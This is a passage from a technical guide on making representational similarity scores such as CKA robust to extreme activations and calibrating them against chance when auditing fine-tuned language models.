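Removal methods show how much a row affects the overall score, but not whether the two models represent that particular input alike. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, proposed a measure for this called pointwise normalized kernel alignment, or PNKA. For input $i$, it is the cosine between row $i$ of $K$ and row $i$ of $L$:

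$$\mathrm{PNKA}_i=\frac{\sum_jK_{ij}L_{ij}}{\|K_i\|\,\|L_i\|}$$

where $K_i$ and $L_i$ are those two rows. The value is high if the input has the same pattern of inner products with the other inputs in both models. Like linear CKA, it ignores rotation and uniform scaling.

Kolling and colleagues compared pairs of image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. CKA at the layer before the output was above 0.9, but about 710 images had a PNKA below 0.85. The two networks disagreed most often on how to classify low-scoring images. When the researchers distorted a tenth of the images, those images scored lower than the rest. A high overall score can therefore hide a minority of inputs that the models represent quite differently, and in a safety audit that minority might contain the harmful prompts.

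In another experiment, closer to a fine-tuning audit, they compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, before and after treatments meant to remove gender stereotypes. The largest changes were in words that are gendered by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress", and not, as one would expect, in stereotyped pairs such as "doctor" and "nurse". Two of the three treatments had mainly strengthened the gender information in the words gendered by definition. An overall score would have shown that the embeddings changed, but not which words changed most.

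PNKA also has a simple relation to linear CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_i\frac{\|K_i\|\,\|L_i\|}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}\,\mathrm{PNKA}_i$$

CKA is thus a weighted sum of the pointwise scores, and the weights show which inputs it depends on. In the example with two shared extremes, the two extreme prompts hold 96 per cent of the weight. The plain average of PNKA gives every input the same weight, so a wide gap between it and CKA suggests that a few inputs dominate CKA.

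Equal weights do not make PNKA robust. As with cosine distance, centring shifts every ordinary row away from the extreme ones, which gives all the ordinary rows a similar pattern of inner products with them. If the extremes are shared and make up a share $e$ of the rows, an ordinary row's PNKA is roughly

$$\frac{c+r^2e}{1+r^2e}$$

where $c$ is the bulk CKA. In the example with two shared extremes, this raises the typical score of the other 62 prompts from 0.30 to 0.88. An auditor can avoid the problem by subtracting the mean of the bulk instead of the mean of all rows, or by removing the extreme rows before computing PNKA. Either way, the ordinary prompts return to about 0.30, and the auditor can then see which of them changed most.

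## Choosing a robust score

Once an auditor knows which points dominate a score, they can choose a score that those points cannot dominate. No single method suits every audit, because one that limits long rows may do nothing about large columns, and every method discards some information that fine-tuning could have changed.

### One example, three remedies

The square and the stretched square have a linear CKA of 0.86. Suppose we add the fifth row from the earlier example. This row is either (0, 0, 10) in both models, or (0, 0, 10) in the reference model and (0, 0, 0) in the fine-tuned one.

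The simplest remedy is to delete the longest row from both matrices. This leaves the original four points, so the score is 0.86 again in both cases.

An auditor who wants to keep all five inputs can scale every row to unit length. The column medians are zero in both models, so the rows need no shift first. Scaling turns (1, 1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the fifth row into (0, 0, 1). After the usual centring, the squared inner products of the four points sum to 8 in the reference model and 10.88 in the fine-tuned one. The fifth row adds only 0.64 to each sum, and to the sum of products between the models. CKA with the shared extreme is then

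$$\frac{8+0.64}{\sqrt{(8+0.64)(10.88+0.64)}} = 0.87$$

Clipping replaces any entry beyond a limit with the limit itself. Suppose the limit is the 95th percentile of the absolute values in each matrix. With 15 entries per matrix and the usual interpolation, the limit is 3.7 for the reference model and 4.4 for the fine-tuned one, so the fifth row becomes (0, 0, 3.7) and (0, 0, 4.4), respectively.

| Fifth row | No remedy | Longest row deleted | Rows at unit length | Cells clipped at the 95th percentile |
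|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme in both models | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Extreme in one model | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

Clipping at the 95th percentile does badly in the second case because one entry out of 15 is 6.7 per cent of the matrix, and the limit allows for only 5 per cent of entries to be extreme. The extreme entry therefore affects the limit used to clip it. Clipping at the 90th percentile gives 0.86 and 0.85.

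### Excluding rows by a fixed rule

When extreme rows occur at known positions, the auditor can list those positions in advance and delete the rows from both matrices. The list might include the first token of every prompt and all special tokens, such as BOS and padding. The auditor has to delete the rows before any averaging or centring, as in the study by Cárdenas Piepereit, which dropped the first position and special tokens.

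Exclusion removes only the kinds of rows it names, however many there are, so the breakdown point of linear CKA is still $1/n$. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the first full stop or line break also produces an extreme row. Suppose each 512-token sequence has one such row, with 30 times the norm of the others, and the bulk's PR is 25. Even after every start token is deleted, these rows raise CKA from 0.20 on the bulk to 0.99.

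The model also depends on the excluded rows. In a pilot run, Cárdenas Piepereit replaced the activation at the first position with a vector derived from another model, and attention failed for the rest of the generated text. An audit that leaves out start tokens should therefore compare them separately, for example by reporting the average length of their activation vectors in each model and the cosine between the two average vectors.

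### Trimming a set share of rows

Trimming deals with extreme rows that nobody could list in advance.

1. Subtract each column's median and compute the length of every row in each model.
2. Divide the lengths by that model's median length.
3. For each input, keep the larger of its two ratios, so that one-sided extremes count too.
4. Delete the inputs with the largest ratios from both matrices, up to a share fixed beforehand.
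5. Centre the remaining rows on their mean and compute the score.

If the claim is about particular layers, the auditor should delete the same inputs at every layer. Otherwise a difference between two layers may come only from having deleted different inputs.

Trimming protects the score as long as the extreme rows make up no more than the trimmed share. A single extreme row beyond that share can move linear CKA to either end of its range. In the earlier example with 500 start tokens among 20,000 rows, trimming 1 per cent removes only 200 of them and leaves the score at 0.9998, although the bulk CKA is 0.20.

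The right share of images to trim varies between models. In their experiments on dominant images, Nguyen and colleagues needed to remove only 1 per cent of the images in one training run, but more in the others. A good precaution is to plot the score against the trimmed share, from 0 to perhaps 10 per cent. If the score changes sharply and then levels off, the level part describes the bulk of the images.

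The auditor must select rows by length, never by how far they moved between the models, because deleting the rows that moved most removes the evidence of change and raises the score regardless of what fine-tuning did. Selecting rows by their effect on the score has a similar flaw. The removal searches in the previous section are good diagnostics, but they produce a worst case, which should not replace the audit's main score.

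Trimming discards everything the models do on the deleted inputs, which could include a rare behaviour that the audit was meant to find.

### Scaling rows to unit length

Scaling keeps every input but gives each one equal weight. The auditor subtracts a robust centre from each row, divides the row by its new length, subtracts the column means from the resulting matrix and computes linear CKA. The column medians are a convenient robust centre because they stay bounded even when almost half the rows are arbitrary.

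Subtracting the mean first undoes most of the benefit, because it shifts all the ordinary rows away from the start tokens, as it does with cosine distance. With 40-token prompts, start tokens 100 times as long as other rows and a bulk PR of 25, a bulk CKA of 0.20 becomes 0.94. Subtracting the column medians instead gives 0.21.

No single row can dominate the scaled score, but a large group can. A group of identical extreme rows that makes up a share $e$ of the data has $e\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ times the bulk's weight. With a PR of 25, the group matches the bulk's weight at a fifth of the rows and raises the CKA from 0.20 for the bulk alone to 0.60.

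A drawback of the scaled score is that it ignores changes in length. Suppose fine-tuning moves two opposite corners of the square from (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (3, 3) and (−3, −3) and leaves the others alone. Linear CKA falls to 0.78, but the scaled score is exactly 1.00. The scaled score would also miss a fine-tune that made a model's internal response to some prompts much weaker without changing its direction.

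The direction of a row close to the centre is mostly noise, and scaling gives that noise as much weight as a real signal. Scaling also does not help against extreme columns, because these make every row point along the same dimension.

### Rescaling or dropping columns

Dividing each column by its standard deviation gives all dimensions equal weight, but a few extreme cells can inflate the standard deviation so much that the column's ordinary entries shrink to almost zero. The median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of a column's entries from their median, avoids this because it stays bounded even when almost half the rows contain arbitrary values.

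In a fine-tuning audit, the choice of which model's spread to divide by also matters. If a layer has 25 uncorrelated columns of equal spread and fine-tuning only multiplies one of them by 60, linear CKA between the original and fine-tuned layers is 0.20.

| Divide each column by | Column multiplied by 60 | Square and stretched square |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Its spread in the reference model | 0.20 | 0.86 |
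| Its spread in its own model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The larger of its two spreads | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Using each model's own spread erases every change in a column's scale, including the only change in the four-point example. Using the reference model's spread for both keeps such changes visible but gives no protection against a column that became extreme during fine-tuning. Using the larger of the two spreads is a reasonable compromise.

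MAD scaling doesn't shrink extreme cells relative to the rest of their column, so the auditor should also deal with extreme rows and cells. It fails when more than half the rows in a column have the same value, because the MAD is then zero. This is common in image networks that set negative activations to zero. MAD scaling also magnifies columns that barely vary and may contain only noise. None of the audits discussed so far used the MAD, and the reproduction in *Beyond QA Matching* divided by the standard deviation.

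A blunter option is to drop whole columns. *How Perturbations Propagate* drops the five dimensions that vary most on clean text at each layer, which is five of 768 in the smallest GPT-2. This keeps every row, but it removes massive activations only if they occur in those five columns.

Dropping the five columns with the highest variance may not be enough. Macocco and colleagues found up to 38 outlier dimensions in a model's last layer, and models use them to predict common words. An auditor who drops columns should rank them in both models, choose how many to drop from the screening results, and report the score after dropping the same number of random columns. If a layer has no extreme columns, the five with the highest variance may be the most informative ones.

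### Clipping cells

Clipping is the most common of these remedies in work that compares different models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that vision and language models come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. For its cross-modal comparisons, it averages a language model's tokens at each layer, clips elements above the 95th percentile, and scales each row to unit length. It then finds the 10 nearest neighbours among 1,024 image-caption pairs. It justifies the clipping by saying that transformers have "emergent outliers".

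*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) follows the same protocol, clipping at the 0.95 quantile before computing linear CKA as well as nearest-neighbour overlap.

The appendix to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* does not specify whether the percentile refers to signed or absolute values, or whether it is computed over each row, each column or the whole matrix. Under a literal reading, only elements above the percentile are truncated, which would leave large negative values in place. An auditor should use absolute values and state what the percentile is computed over.

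Clipping at the 95th percentile is also stricter than necessary for massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations are massive, but this clipping changes about 2,000. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, it changes about 200 entries in a typical row. The auditor can use the screening step that lists the largest cells to see how many are extreme, then set a milder limit that still covers them all.

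Clipping works when the share of extreme cells is below the share it clips. It works less well when some rows are extreme in every column. If such rows make up 2.5 per cent of the data, clipping at the 95th percentile still leaves them a little over twice as long as the others. With a PR of 25, this raises a bulk CKA of 0.20 to about 0.44. If they make up 5 per cent, the clipping limit is no longer reliable.

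The order of operations matters here too. The extreme column in the opening section had the values 58, 61, 60 and 61. Clipping them at 2 makes all four equal, which erases the column's information. Subtracting the median of 60.5 first gives −2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and clipping then changes only the first value, to −2.

When activations are averaged over tokens, losing a column can help if the start token has made it reflect mainly prompt length. Clipping before centring sets all the column's values to the limit, which removes that effect. If the auditor still has the separate token activations, averaging them again without the first token is cleaner.

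### Scores based on ranks and neighbours

Spearman RSA and nearest-neighbour overlap barely respond to a few long rows, so they need no special preprocessing for them.

Cárdenas Piepereit's comparison of Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5 gives some evidence that neighbours are also less sensitive to large dimensions.

| Score in the middle layers | Trained models | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.013 to 0.015 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
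| Procrustes | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

Only the overlap ranks the trained models as more similar than the untrained ones, as one would expect if training teaches both models something about the same words. But the comparison covers only one pair of models and 24 pairs of concepts. In the same study, a network trained to translate Qwen2's activations into FLAN-T5's found the right match 5 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, so the low CKA for the trained models may be partly correct. The high scores for random weights are clearer evidence of a problem.

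Neighbour scores ignore the global layout of the representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives this as a reason to use them, because the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. In a safety audit, however, the distances between dissimilar inputs can matter most. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts form two separate clusters, and fine-tuning halves the distance between them without changing either cluster internally. As long as the clusters don't touch, the neighbour overlap stays at 1.00. An auditor who uses neighbour scores should therefore also report the distance between the class means.

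The same paper defines a compromise called CKNNA, which computes CKA only over pairs that are neighbours in both models. CKNNA still uses the inner products, so it is not robust by itself. Start tokens are one another's nearest neighbours, and the very large products between them stay in the sum unless the auditor first scales the rows to unit length.

A newer neighbour score also limits the weights. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, borrow a kernel from UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. If $x_j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x_i$, the kernel value is

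$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

and otherwise it is 0. Here $d$ is the distance, $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ takes whatever value makes row $i$ of the table sum to a fixed constant. Manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA) is then the cosine between the two models' tables after centring each row. A remote row gets the same total weight as any other and rarely appears in another row's list, so Islam and colleagues describe the kernel as less sensitive to lone outliers. Like any score built on neighbour lists, it remains exposed to rows near the centre that enter many lists at once.

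Islam and colleagues mostly test whether MKA captures the shape of the data. In one experiment, five concentric rings of points collapse into one another step by step. MKA ranked the stages correctly for every $k$ they tried, while CKA using an RBF kernel with its bandwidth set to the median distance did not. In another, modelled on the two-cube test by Davari and colleagues, one of two clouds of points moves away from the other. CKA falls as the gap grows, but MKA settles at a high value. Islam and colleagues consider the high value correct because the shape of the data has not changed. An auditor might disagree, because the audit may need to detect half the inputs moving away as a block.

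The evidence from real networks is mixed. In a ResNet-50 image network, the block of similar layers that CKA shows was fainter under MKA and disappeared in the later layers. On ReSi, a benchmark of six tests for similarity scores, MKA had the best average rank for image models and tied with other local scores for graph networks. Ordinary CKA clearly won for language models, though the only ones tested were BERT and ALBERT, which are small by current standards. Islam and colleagues note that a simpler score, RBF CKA restricted to each row's nearest neighbours, does as well as MKA and often better. MKA is therefore more useful as a cross-check than as the main score in a language-model audit.

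### Estimators from robust statistics

Statisticians have developed more refined remedies but tested them on other kinds of data, such as genetic measurements, so using them on activations is a new application.

The closest to CKA are the robust covariance operators of Alam and colleagues. An ordinary covariance matrix is the average of the products $x_iy_i^\top$, one for each row, and this average minimizes the sum of squared distances to them. Alam and colleagues replace the square with a loss that grows more slowly, such as Huber's, which is quadratic up to a cut-off $c$ and linear beyond it. In an earlier paper, Alam, Fukumizu and Wang (2016), in *Robust Kernel (Cross-) Covariance Operators in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space*, set out the algorithm:

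1. Give every row the same weight and compute the weighted average of the products.
2. Measure the distance $t$ between each row's product and that average.
3. With Huber's loss, give a row a weight of 1 if $t$ is below $c$ and $c/t$ otherwise, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Repeat until the total loss barely changes.

The same procedure first finds a robust centre for each model. A row whose product is 10,000 times the cut-off gets about a ten-thousandth of the usual weight, so it contributes no more than a row at the cut-off. Hampel's and Tukey's losses give very distant rows no weight.

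Alam and colleagues used these operators for kernel CCA and tested them on simulated data and on combined genetic and brain-imaging data. One could build a robust CKA by inserting robust versions of $\Sigma_{XY}$, $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ into its covariance formula. But if each operator has its own weights, the result is no longer a cosine and can exceed 1. Using the smallest of each row's three weights in all three operators avoids this, because the score is then ordinary CKA on scaled-down rows.

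Memory use may also be a problem. Implemented literally, the algorithm stores $n^3$ numbers, or a billion for 1,000 rows. An auditor who uses linear kernels can work with the much smaller covariance matrices instead.

Leyder and colleagues leave the score alone and transform the data. Their biloop transformation first shifts and scales each variable so that its median is 0 and its MAD is 1. It then turns every value $x$ into two numbers:

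$$u = \pm\,4\left[1-\cos\left(2\pi\tanh\frac{x}{4}\right)\right],\qquad v=\sin\left(2\pi\tanh\frac{x}{4}\right)$$

where $u$ takes the sign of $x$. As $x$ grows, the point $(u,v)$ moves away from the origin along an ellipse and then comes back. A value of 1 lands at (3.9, 1.0), 2.2 at (8.0, 0.0), 5 at (1.7, −0.8) and 10 at (0.01, −0.08). Very distant values therefore end up near the median, although different values never land on exactly the same point. The final step is to compute ordinary distance correlation on the transformed data.

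In one simulation, Leyder and colleagues replaced a growing share of 500 pairs of normally distributed values with a small, distant cloud of points. Ordinary distance correlation changed most, versions based on ranks or normal scores changed less, and the biloop version barely changed. They also added 5 per cent outliers to independent variables and tested for dependence. As the outliers moved further out, all the tests began to give more false alarms than intended, but the biloop test returned to roughly its intended rate of 10 per cent when the outliers were very distant.

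The biloop version is weaker when the real relation lies in the largest values, because it discounts them. Using it on activations would mean applying it to each column separately, which doubles the number of columns. Columns with many large but genuine values would also lose much of their information.

Another approach, median-of-means, splits the data into blocks, averages within each block, and takes the median of the block results. *MONK* (Lerasle, Szabó and colleagues, 2018) applies it to kernel means and to a kernel distance between two distributions, and proves that it withstands a number of corrupted points up to almost half the number of blocks. The paper does not cover CKA, but a simple adaptation would be to compute CKA in each block and report the median. With 1,000 pooled prompts in 10 blocks, four odd prompts can spoil at most four blocks, so the median still comes from clean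 ones. This would not work for start tokens because there are too many of them. With 40-token prompts, random blocks could have at most 27 rows if half of them are to contain no start token, and standard CKA is strongly biased upwards with so few rows.

The numerator of CKA is a measure of dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). In *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, Schrab and Kim (2024) construct HSIC-based permutation tests that control false alarms even if some of the data are corrupt. In their experiments, the tests detected real dependence much more often than alternatives adapted from privacy research. But the tests can only detect whether two sets of activations are related at all. A fine-tuned model is almost always related to its reference, so a positive result would not show that it is unchanged.

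*Differentially Private Permutation Tests* (2023) shows that, for kernels with values between 0 and 1, changing one row can move the square root of HSIC by at most $4(n-1)/n^2$, or about 0.004 with 1,000 rows. A linear kernel has no such limit, which is another reason to prefer an RBF kernel with its bandwidth set to the median distance when single rows are the concern. *A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test* (2022) proposes a faster test based on HSIC and leaves a robust version to future work.

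### Report the raw score too

An audit should always report the raw score next to the robust one, because the gap between them is itself a finding. Leyder and colleagues show this with data on 7,129 genes in 38 leukaemia patients. For one gene, ordinary distance correlation with the type of leukaemia was 0.318 and highly significant, but the biloop version was close to zero. The difference came from four patients with very high values, who all had the same type of leukaemia. For another gene, a single patient's data had hidden a relation, and using the biloop raised the score from 0.055 to 0.175.

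Neither score is wrong in these cases. Leyder and colleagues think the four extreme values may well be correct. If so, the raw score reflects something real about those patients. In a similarity audit, a raw score far above the robust one suggests shared extremes, and a raw score far below it suggests one-sided extremes. If a report gives only the robust score, its readers will not know these rows exist.

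Reporting both also makes it harder to choose a remedy for the verdict it gives. With this many methods and settings, an auditor could probably find one that gives the desired verdict. The audit plan should therefore name the remedy, its settings and a cross-check before anyone computes a score, and the report should list the rows or columns that the remedy removed. The auditor should also set the threshold again with the same remedy applied.

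The table below gives a starting point for each kind of extreme activation. If more than about a tenth of the rows are extreme, they form a group that should have its own score.

| Kind of extreme | Claim at stake | First choice | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or special tokens, long in both models | the model is unchanged, or derives from the other | exclude those positions, then linear CKA | nearest-neighbour overlap on the same rows, and a separate comparison of the start tokens |
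| A few prompts, long in both models | the model is unchanged, or unlearned knowledge is only hidden | trim a fixed share of rows | Spearman RSA on all prompts |
| A few prompts, long in one model | safety structure was lost, or unlearned knowledge is gone | scale rows to unit length around the column medians | trimming, and a behavioural test on those prompts |
| Long rows that differ between layers | the change is confined to certain layers | trim the same inputs at every layer | Spearman RSA at every layer |
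| Columns with a very large spread | any | divide by the larger of the two MADs | drop those columns, then the same number of random ones |
| Scattered single cells | any | subtract column medians, then clip at a limit based on the screening | Spearman RSA on the unclipped data |
| Averages that include the first token | any | average again without it | clip the original averages |
| More than a tenth of the rows | any | score the extreme rows and the bulk separately | nearest-neighbour overlap on all rows |

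## Testing a score against chance and sampling error

Even after an auditor has dealt with the extreme rows, a CKA of 0.30 could mean that two models are weakly similar or not similar at all, because unrelated models also score above 0. The auditor needs to know what score chance alone would produce and how much the measured score would change with different prompts. They also need scores from harmless fine-tunes for comparison.

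### What unrelated models score

Suppose two models have nothing in common, and each spreads its activations evenly over $d$ dimensions. With $n$ inputs, standard linear CKA between them is about

$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 64 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.985.

The cause is the diagonal of each inner-product table, which holds every row's product with itself. If each entry has variance 1, this product is about 4,096 in both models, while the product of two different rows is typically about 64 in magnitude. The diagonal therefore supplies 98.5 per cent of each table's sum of squares, and the diagonals of any two models match. Real similarity can only affect the remaining 1.5 per cent. If two models had a CKA of 0.25 over an unlimited number of inputs, measuring it on 64 inputs would give about 0.988. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*,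 prove that the score approaches 1 as such a pair gains dimensions, however weak the true similarity.

Real activations are far from evenly spread, which lowers the chance level. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, give the average score over all random pairings of the rows as

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}$$

where both participation ratios come from the same $n$ rows. With 64 prompts, a PR of 62 in both models gives 0.98, but a PR of 16 gives only 0.25. Low values are common. In a standard 2-billion-parameter model, *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) measured a related ratio, computed over single dimensions instead of principal components, and found that it fell below 5 per cent of the layer's width by about layer 10.

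Audit reports should give the participation ratio or a shuffled score next to any CKA from a small probe set. Without either, it is hard to interpret the CKA of 0.983 that Hossain and colleagues reported for their repaired guard model on 64 samples.

### Debiased CKA and its limits

Debiased CKA removes the diagonal. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the uncentred inner-product tables with zeros on the diagonal, $\tilde k_i$ and $\tilde l_i$ the sums of their rows, and $\tilde k$ and $\tilde l$ the sums of all their entries. The estimator is

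$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i\tilde k_i\tilde l_i+\frac{\tilde k\,\tilde l}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]$$

and debiased CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. The last two terms do the work of centring. The score averages about 0 for unrelated models and can be slightly negative.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* compared image networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity, first with each image matched to its own recording and then with the recordings shuffled. Standard CKA was the same both times, so it did not reflect how the brain responded to particular images. Debiased CKA was about zero both times. With brain scans, debiased CKA was slightly positive for the matched data and zero for the shuffled data.

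Debiasing removes the average effect of chance but not the noise. Bavaud (2022), in *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration*, derived the variance of linear CKA between unrelated representations. His result implies that, if the rows have similar lengths, the debiased score has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt2/n$ for $n$ inputs, which is 0.02 with 64 inputs and about 0.15 with 10. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, point out that a ratio of unbiased estimates is still slightly biased.

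Their main concern is a different error, which arises when researchers record only some of the neurons. If an auditor records $Q$ randomly chosen columns from each model, separately, debiased CKA shrinks by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{1+(\mathrm{PR}-1)/Q}$$

when both models have the same participation ratio. With a PR of 100 and 100 columns, a true similarity of 1 becomes 0.50. Chun and colleagues confirmed the effect by comparing two separate sets of electrodes in the same region of a monkey's brain. The true CKA was 1, but both standard and debiased CKA came out much lower. An auditor can avoid this error by recording every dimension of the layer.

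### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the score $s$ on the correctly paired rows.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each input in one model is paired with a random input in the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as the critical value $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
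4. Rescale the real score so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

5. Compute a p-value by counting the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, adding 1, and dividing by the number of shuffles plus 1.

A score of 0.90 with a critical value of 0.60 becomes 0.75. For linear CKA, the calculation takes little compute because shuffling only reorders a table of inner products that the auditor already has. Gröger and colleagues ran 200 shuffles in 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card.

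If a study reports only the best match among many pairs of layers, it has to calibrate the maximum score, because the largest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. For each shuffle, the auditor applies the same reordering to every layer of one model, recomputes the scores for all pairs, and records the highest, then compares the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. In simulations with unrelated models, calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum still gave inflated scores for deeper models, while calibrating the maximum itself did not.

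Gröger and colleagues used this method to recheck the evidence that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images and measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
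| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fewer pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Much of the apparent trend in linear CKA came from larger models having more dimensions and more layers to choose from. Debiased CKA already corrects for the number of dimensions, so its drop probably comes from calibrating the choice of layer. Neighbour overlap hardly changed because its chance level is only $k/(n-1)$, about 0.01 here, for any number of dimensions.

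All 204 pairs remained statistically significant under both kinds of score, so significance did not distinguish the scores that kept their trend from those that lost it. An audit should therefore report the calibrated score as well as the p-value.

### A shared extreme passes the test

Shuffling does not protect against extreme rows. Suppose one row dominates both models. With the correct pairing, the two extremes coincide and linear CKA is close to 1. A shuffle nearly always separates them, and the score drops to about

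$$\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}$$

which is 0.00025 for 64 prompts. Only one shuffle in $n$ happens to keep them together. The real score then looks far above chance, even if the models treat every other input differently.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 64 prompts, one of which is 10 times the typical length in both models. The bulk has a PR of 16 and a CKA of 0.30.

| | All 64 prompts | Extreme prompt removed |
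|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.6 | 16 |
| Linear CKA | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Average shuffled score | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Critical value | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Calibrated score | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The extreme prompt misleads the auditor by both raising the score and lowering the chance level. With the prompt included, the calibrated score is 0.98 and the p-value is at most about 1/64, or 0.016, even though the models are barely more alike than chance without it.

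The test is correct, because its null hypothesis is that the models are unrelated, and two models that share an extreme prompt are related. But its result is not evidence about the other 63 prompts. Gröger and colleagues found that their method worked on data with many extreme values, but they drew the two sets of data independently, so the extremes in one had no tendency to coincide with those in the other.

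The shuffled scores can reveal a single dominant row. In this example, 1.6 per cent of them lie near 0.98, well apart from the rest. With several thousand shuffles, raising the critical value from the 95th to the 99th percentile would therefore move it from 0.04 to about 0.98. The shuffled scores don't reveal start tokens in this way, because with 500 of them among 20,000 rows, a random shuffle will almost never line them up again. The auditor should therefore remove or limit the extreme rows first, then calibrate the resulting score.

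### The bootstrap and its two humps

The bootstrap measures how much the score depends on the particular prompts. The auditor draws $n$ prompts at random from the $n$ in the probe set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. After perhaps 1,000 such draws, the middle 95 per cent of the scores gives an interval. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) recommends the bootstrap for RSA because it needs few assumptions.

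A given prompt is missing from a resample with probability

$$\left(1-\frac1n\right)^n\approx 0.37$$

If the score depends mainly on one prompt, about 37 per cent of the resamples will lack that prompt, and a histogram of the resampled scores will have two humps. In the example above, they are near 0.98 and around 0.4. An interval from 0.4 to 0.98 would not show that almost no resample gives a score near the middle, so the auditor should always look at the histogram.

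Repeated prompts move the lower hump from 0.30 to 0.4. Two copies of a prompt have a large inner product in both models, which raises both standard and debiased CKA. Drawing half the prompts without repeats avoids this problem, but the resulting spread has to be adjusted for the smaller sample.

A wide bootstrap interval is a less reliable warning when several prompts are extreme, because any one of them left in a resample can keep the score high. With 64 prompts, about 13 per cent of resamples omit both of two extreme prompts, but only 1.6 per cent omit all of four, which is too few to affect a 95 per cent interval. Resamples never omit all of hundreds of start tokens, so the interval can be extremely narrow around 0.9999. A narrow interval means only that similar prompts would give a similar score. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), for example, reports bootstrap intervals with an average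 width of 0.019 for a measure based on CKA. CKA itself fell by 0.05 to 0.40 in the affected layers, which is better evidence that shared extremes did not dominate there.

### Keeping each prompt's tokens together

When every token has its own row, the auditor should resample whole prompts. Tokens from one prompt share a topic and context, so 40 of them carry less information than 40 tokens from different prompts. If any two tokens from the same 40-token prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of a simple average is $1+39\times0.1=4.9$ times what it would be with independent tokens. Resampling single tokens would then make the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

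Shuffling has the same problem. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantee requires interchangeable rows, and that grouped rows need shuffles that keep the groups intact. If all tokens of a prompt had the same vector, 500 prompts of 40 tokens would amount to 500 datapoints. With a PR of 25, the chance level would then be 0.05, but shuffling single tokens would give 0.001.

If the prompts have equal length, the auditor can shuffle whole prompts and leave each token at its position, so that start tokens change places only with other start tokens. If every prompt opens with the same BOS marker, the start-token rows are identical. They match in every shuffle, which makes the shuffled scores almost as high as the real one, and the calibrated score then depends on the other tokens, as it should. If the prompts open with different words, the start tokens' activation norms vary, and a match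 in those norms alone can make the calibrated score high, so excluding the start tokens is safer.

Prompts written from one template should also stay together, as should exact duplicates.

### Choosing the null hypothesis

Shuffling only tests whether two models are related, and a fine-tuned model and its reference almost always are. The useful null hypothesis is usually that the model is as similar to its reference as harmless fine-tunes are.

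| Null hypothesis | How to build it | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The models are unrelated | shuffle the inputs | the models respond to the inputs in related ways |
| Only the inputs make them similar | run the same inputs through networks with random weights | training made the models more alike than the inputs alone would |
| They are as similar as independently trained models | train the same design from different random starting weights | the models are closer than independent training would make them |
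| The change is no larger than in harmless fine-tuning | fine-tune the reference on harmless data with the same settings | the model changed more than ordinary fine-tuning would explain |

The second null matters because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in any network. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found a CKA of 0.99 between the first layers of two random image networks, but only 0.95 between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. After they subtracted the part of each inner-product table that was predictable from the images, the random pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair scored higher, at 0.72, as one would expect. They used only 20 images for this comparison, so small-sample bias may also have contributed to the 0.99.

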